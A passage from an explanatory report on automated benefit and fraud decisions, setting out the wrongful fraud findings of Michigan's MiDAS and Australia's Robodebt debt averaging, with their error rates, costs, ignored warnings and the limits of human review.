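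Automatic approval can also favor claimants with complete, typed medical records over those whose records are handwritten, scattered or missing. Social Security staff already think that claimants with better health care are more likely to win. If software approves mostly well-documented claims, people with poor access to doctors will make up a larger share of those waiting for a human decision. The agency could reduce this disparity by using the staff time it saves to help those people obtain records.

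Staff who receive the claims that the software didn't approve may treat the lack of approval as a reason to refuse them. In the VA's death program, a claim can fail a rule just because the software can't read a document. An agency should tell staff which rule the claim failed and that the software has not recommended a refusal. It should then check whether people with the same evidence are more likely to be refused after the software has passed their claim to staff.

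The VA uses a related design to protect veterans' payments from theft. Its model flags suspicious changes to veterans' bank details for investigators. The VA says that one or two of every 1,000 changes are fraudulent. If the model caught every fraud but also flagged 1 percent of honest changes, investigators would see five to ten honest changes for each fraudulent one. The VA can justify more false alarms than it could if both mistakes did equal harm, because a false alarm delays an honest change, while a wrong approval sends a veteran's payment to a thief.

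## Two systems that ran with little human review

At Social Security and the VA, software may speed up a claim or even grant it, but staff make any decision to deny it. Michigan and Australia went further and let software accuse people of taking money they weren't owed. Both governments later had to withdraw a very large number of these accusations.

### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan runs its unemployment insurance under a federal program. In October 2013 the state replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which collects taxes from employers and pays benefits. The new system was meant, among other things, to improve customer service and make data more accurate, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*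 (2016) puts the system's cost at $47 million.

MiDAS also decided whether claimants had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that the system did this without human backup from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, on cases dating back as far as 2007.

One basis for these findings was a person's average weekly wage over a quarter. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but the agency needed to know whether someone had worked in a particular week. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. Her wages average about $460 a week over the quarter, so she appears to have worked and hidden her pay in all seven weeks she was unemployed.

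Fraud also requires intent. A claimant who misreads a form and collects too much has to repay the money but hasn't committed fraud. An investigator can ask her what happened, but when MiDAS decided a case alone, it used whatever information the agency already had.

### What the investigators added

In 2016 and 2017, the agency's staff reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the results separately for cases that the software decided alone and cases that it started and then referred to an investigator.

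| | Software alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Overall, staff reversed about 70 percent of the findings. The better-known figure of 93 percent, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an early batch of 22,427 cases.

The investigators seem to have cut the share of wrong findings roughly in half. But their true effect could be much larger, or zero, because the review covered only people the agency had penalized and left out anyone an investigator had cleared.

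If 85 of every 100 accusations that reached investigators were false, as in the software's own cases, investigators must have cleared about 73 of those 85 people for only 44 percent of the remaining findings to be wrong. That is a detection rate of 86 percent, assuming they cleared nobody who was guilty. But if the software sent investigators stronger cases, of which only 44 percent were false, investigators who cleared nobody would have produced the same result.

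The agency didn't assign cases at random, so the published rates can't show which account is more accurate. The investigators' cases also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). People who respond to an inquiry may differ from those who don't. Another 4,955 findings had already gone through appeals, perhaps more from one group than the other. The reviewers presumably knew which findings came from the software alone, and may have reversed those more readily after months of bad publicity.

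Even the division of cases between the groups is uncertain. In May 2017 the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but its final review in August listed 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

### How Robodebt turned annual pay into debts

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income recipients declared with what their employers told the tax office. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the largest and most suspicious discrepancies a year. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, require the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

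The law blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. According to the overview, the scheme began with pilots in 2015 and reversed the burden of proof. The department sent recipients the employer's figure and told them to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't explain it, or simply confirmed the figure, the software divided the pay evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often the whole year.

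Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and then stops work. For the next 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The software averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, it records a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, and a 10 percent penalty raises this to A$6,435.

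Uneven earnings like hers were common. In 2014, about 53 percent of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

Many people also had little chance of correcting the figure. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses and left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some letters asked about pay from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

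Without manual checks, the department could pursue far more cases. In September 2016 it went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, about 52 times its old rate of manual reviews. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone, which would have taken its officers more than 43 years at the old rate.

### What the savings cost to undo

The Australian government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. The commission found two mistakes in the forecast. A discrepancy doesn't always mean an overpayment, and officers had probably already recovered most of the money by selectively reviewing the largest discrepancies each year. Robodebt extended the reviews to hundreds of thousands of cases in which people were likely to owe much less or nothing.

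The table compares the forecast with the main costs. The agencies' costs come from Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, and the amount of the first compensation payment comes from TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The amount of the second settlement comes from SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), and the inquiry's budget comes from APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

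| Robodebt | A$ million |
|---|---|
| **Forecast saving over five years** | **1,700** |
| Costs within government agencies | 971 |
| Compensation agreed in 2020 | 112 |
| Second settlement, with legal and administrative costs | 548.5 |
| Royal commission (budget) | about 30 |
| **Total of these costs** | **about 1,660** |

This total leaves out refunds, because returning money the government had no right to collect cancels a false saving rather than adding a cost. The loss would be smaller if the total subtracted any genuine overpayments that the scheme recovered.

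News reports usually give a higher cost of A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to combine the two settlements with A$1.76 billion in debts, and to omit the agencies' own costs. Much of the A$1.76 billion was probably never collected. TRT World describes it as money recovered, but also reports that the government agreed in 2020 to repay just over A$720 million and drop A$400 million in demands.

The second settlement followed evidence that emerged during the royal commission. Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach approved it in June 2026. It gives about 125,000 people a total of A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. More than half of those paid under the first settlement had received less than A$300. The government expects to make the new payments before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), although the class action's funder has appealed over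 its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

This estimate for Michigan is in hours because the agency's review gave no dollar value for the staff time that MiDAS saved. If an investigator needs an hour to decide a fraud case, the software saved 40,195 hours by deciding 40,195 cases alone. Staff then had to review all of those cases and 22,589 others, which would take 62,784 hours at the same rate. The state would have spent 22,589 more hours on the review than the software had saved, not counting any time spent on appeals.

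It also refunded more than $20.8 million. The full cost of the mistakes is higher, since a class action filed in 2015 also sought damages. But MiDAS may have saved time on collecting taxes and paying benefits, so it would be unfair to count its whole $47 million price as a cost of the fraud findings.

### Why the warnings didn't stop them

In Michigan, the clearest warning came from appeals, only 8 percent of which ended with a judge upholding the fraud finding, according to a February 2016 state audit cited in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of all appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. One person who represented claimants complained of traveling to hearings only to have the case dismissed.

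But few of the accused appealed. Appeals resolved only 4,955 findings, about 7 percent of the total, and when staff finally examined the rest, they reversed most of them. A manager could easily have mistaken the small number of appeals for acceptance. A second state audit found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, which prevented them from appealing in time. The backlog had also started growing in June 2013, before MiDAS launched, so it may have looked like an old problem.

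The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that halted collections from the people affected unless staff individually reviewed and confirmed their cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

Australian officials received much more explicit warnings.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers and policy staff advised that averaging might conflict with the law | The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
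| 2015 | Only about 40 percent of people in the pilots made contact | The department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots |
| December 2016 | A national body for community services told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme, and the government attacked people who complained |
| 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was legal | Officials supplied new advice in its favor and later gave a false explanation of the 2014 advice |
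| While the scheme ran | Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging | The department kept using it |

The tribunal rulings appear in Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The rest of the table comes from the commission's overview.

The tribunal could correct one person's debt while the scheme continued to issue debts to others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level rulings and creating a system for bringing them to senior officials, which suggests that many rulings had little effect beyond the individual case. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, public servants had repeatedly raised concerns,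 but ministers dismissed or ignored them. The forecast savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so taking those concerns seriously would have meant giving up much of the savings.

Some officials also concealed what they knew. In March 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it. One of them, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officials in the policy department while preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. The other, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). The commission didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because there was too little evidence admissible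 in a criminal court.

Better error counts might have alerted Michigan's managers sooner, but they would probably have helped less in Australia, where officials already knew of the main fault. The royal commission recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Unless that body could obtain the files itself, it would still have depended on officials to answer honestly.

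### Whether a human reviewer would have made the same mistakes

A different explanation for both failures is that the rule was wrong, so a person applying it would have been wrong too. Michigan's figures give this considerable support. By May 2017 staff had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some human involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons:

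- In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.
- In 15 percent, staff obtained new information from the claimant.
- In 7.5 percent, relevant information had reached the agency after the original decision.
- In 5 percent, there had been no overpayment in the first place.
- In the remaining 0.5 percent, the state's hearing office had sent the case back.

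So in most of these cases, the agency relied on averages even with human involvement. Leaving the averaging cases out of the reversals lowers the reversal rate from 47.5 percent to about 13 percent. Only the roughly 340 cases without an overpayment look like mistakes that a careful reviewer should have caught under the agency's rules at the time.

A reversal didn't always mean the claimant was innocent, either. Staff reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't cooperate, so some of these claimants may have worked while collecting benefits.

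Still, the rule doesn't explain everything that went wrong in Michigan. In its final summary, which covers both groups, the agency wrote that most reversals involved people who had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The summary doesn't separate the reasons by group, but mistakes about intent were probably more common in the cases the software decided alone, since most of the cases staff had handled involved averaging. Talking to the claimant should help most with mistakes about intent.

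Australia's experience also partly supports the rival explanation. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. The method was still unlawful with staff involved. Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the scheme's development, has called averaging a longstanding practice (Morrison 2026, *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*). He has an obvious interest in the question, but the commission also accepted that the department had used averaging before. It had done so only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their real income.

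Robodebt removed the investigation into what people had earned. An officer responsible for finding that out would have contacted the employer, whereas one whose job was to approve averaged debts would have approved them. The old process was also slow, which limited the damage. Officers applying the same unlawful rule to 20,000 files a year would have harmed far fewer people than software sending 20,000 notices a week.

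If Michigan had told examiners to re-decide a sample of cases by following the manual, they would have averaged the wages again and agreed with MiDAS. To catch the errors, the agency needed lawyers to check the rule and examiners to obtain weekly pay records. The sample could have been small, since by the usual formula 49 cases are enough to measure an error rate of 85 percent to within 10 percentage points. A US federal agency that copied Robodebt's averaging today would have no duty under M-25-21 to check even a sample that small, because the memorandum excludes systems that follow only fixed rules.

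Since August 2015, only trained staff have decided fraud cases in Michigan. But an attorney told Bridge Michigan that he still received calls every day from people with problems like the earlier ones. One caller said the state had kept deducting money from her benefits for an old debt even after it found she had not committed fraud. These accounts don't show how common such problems are, but they suggest that requiring a human decision didn't fix everything.

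### What two failures can't show

MiDAS and Robodebt are famous because they failed, so we can't tell from them how often automated systems fail. Two failures would be alarming if ten agencies had run similar software, but if a thousand had, two might be a better record than human staff would achieve.

Each government also changed several things at once. Australia cut human contact, put the burden of proof on recipients, reviewed payments from several years back and greatly increased the number of cases, so we can't tell from its experience whether restoring just one of the old safeguards would have been enough. Both systems demanded money from people, which makes them weak evidence about software that can only approve claims, such as the VA's program for death benefits.

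The error rates are even less transferable. In the cases that MiDAS decided alone, 85 percent of findings were wrong, so the break-even ratio of the detection rate to the false override rate (d/f) is only about 0.18. A reviewer who reversed findings by tossing a coin would have had a ratio of 1 and made the results more accurate. Reviewers of more accurate software need a much higher ratio to improve results, and many conscientious people would not reach it.
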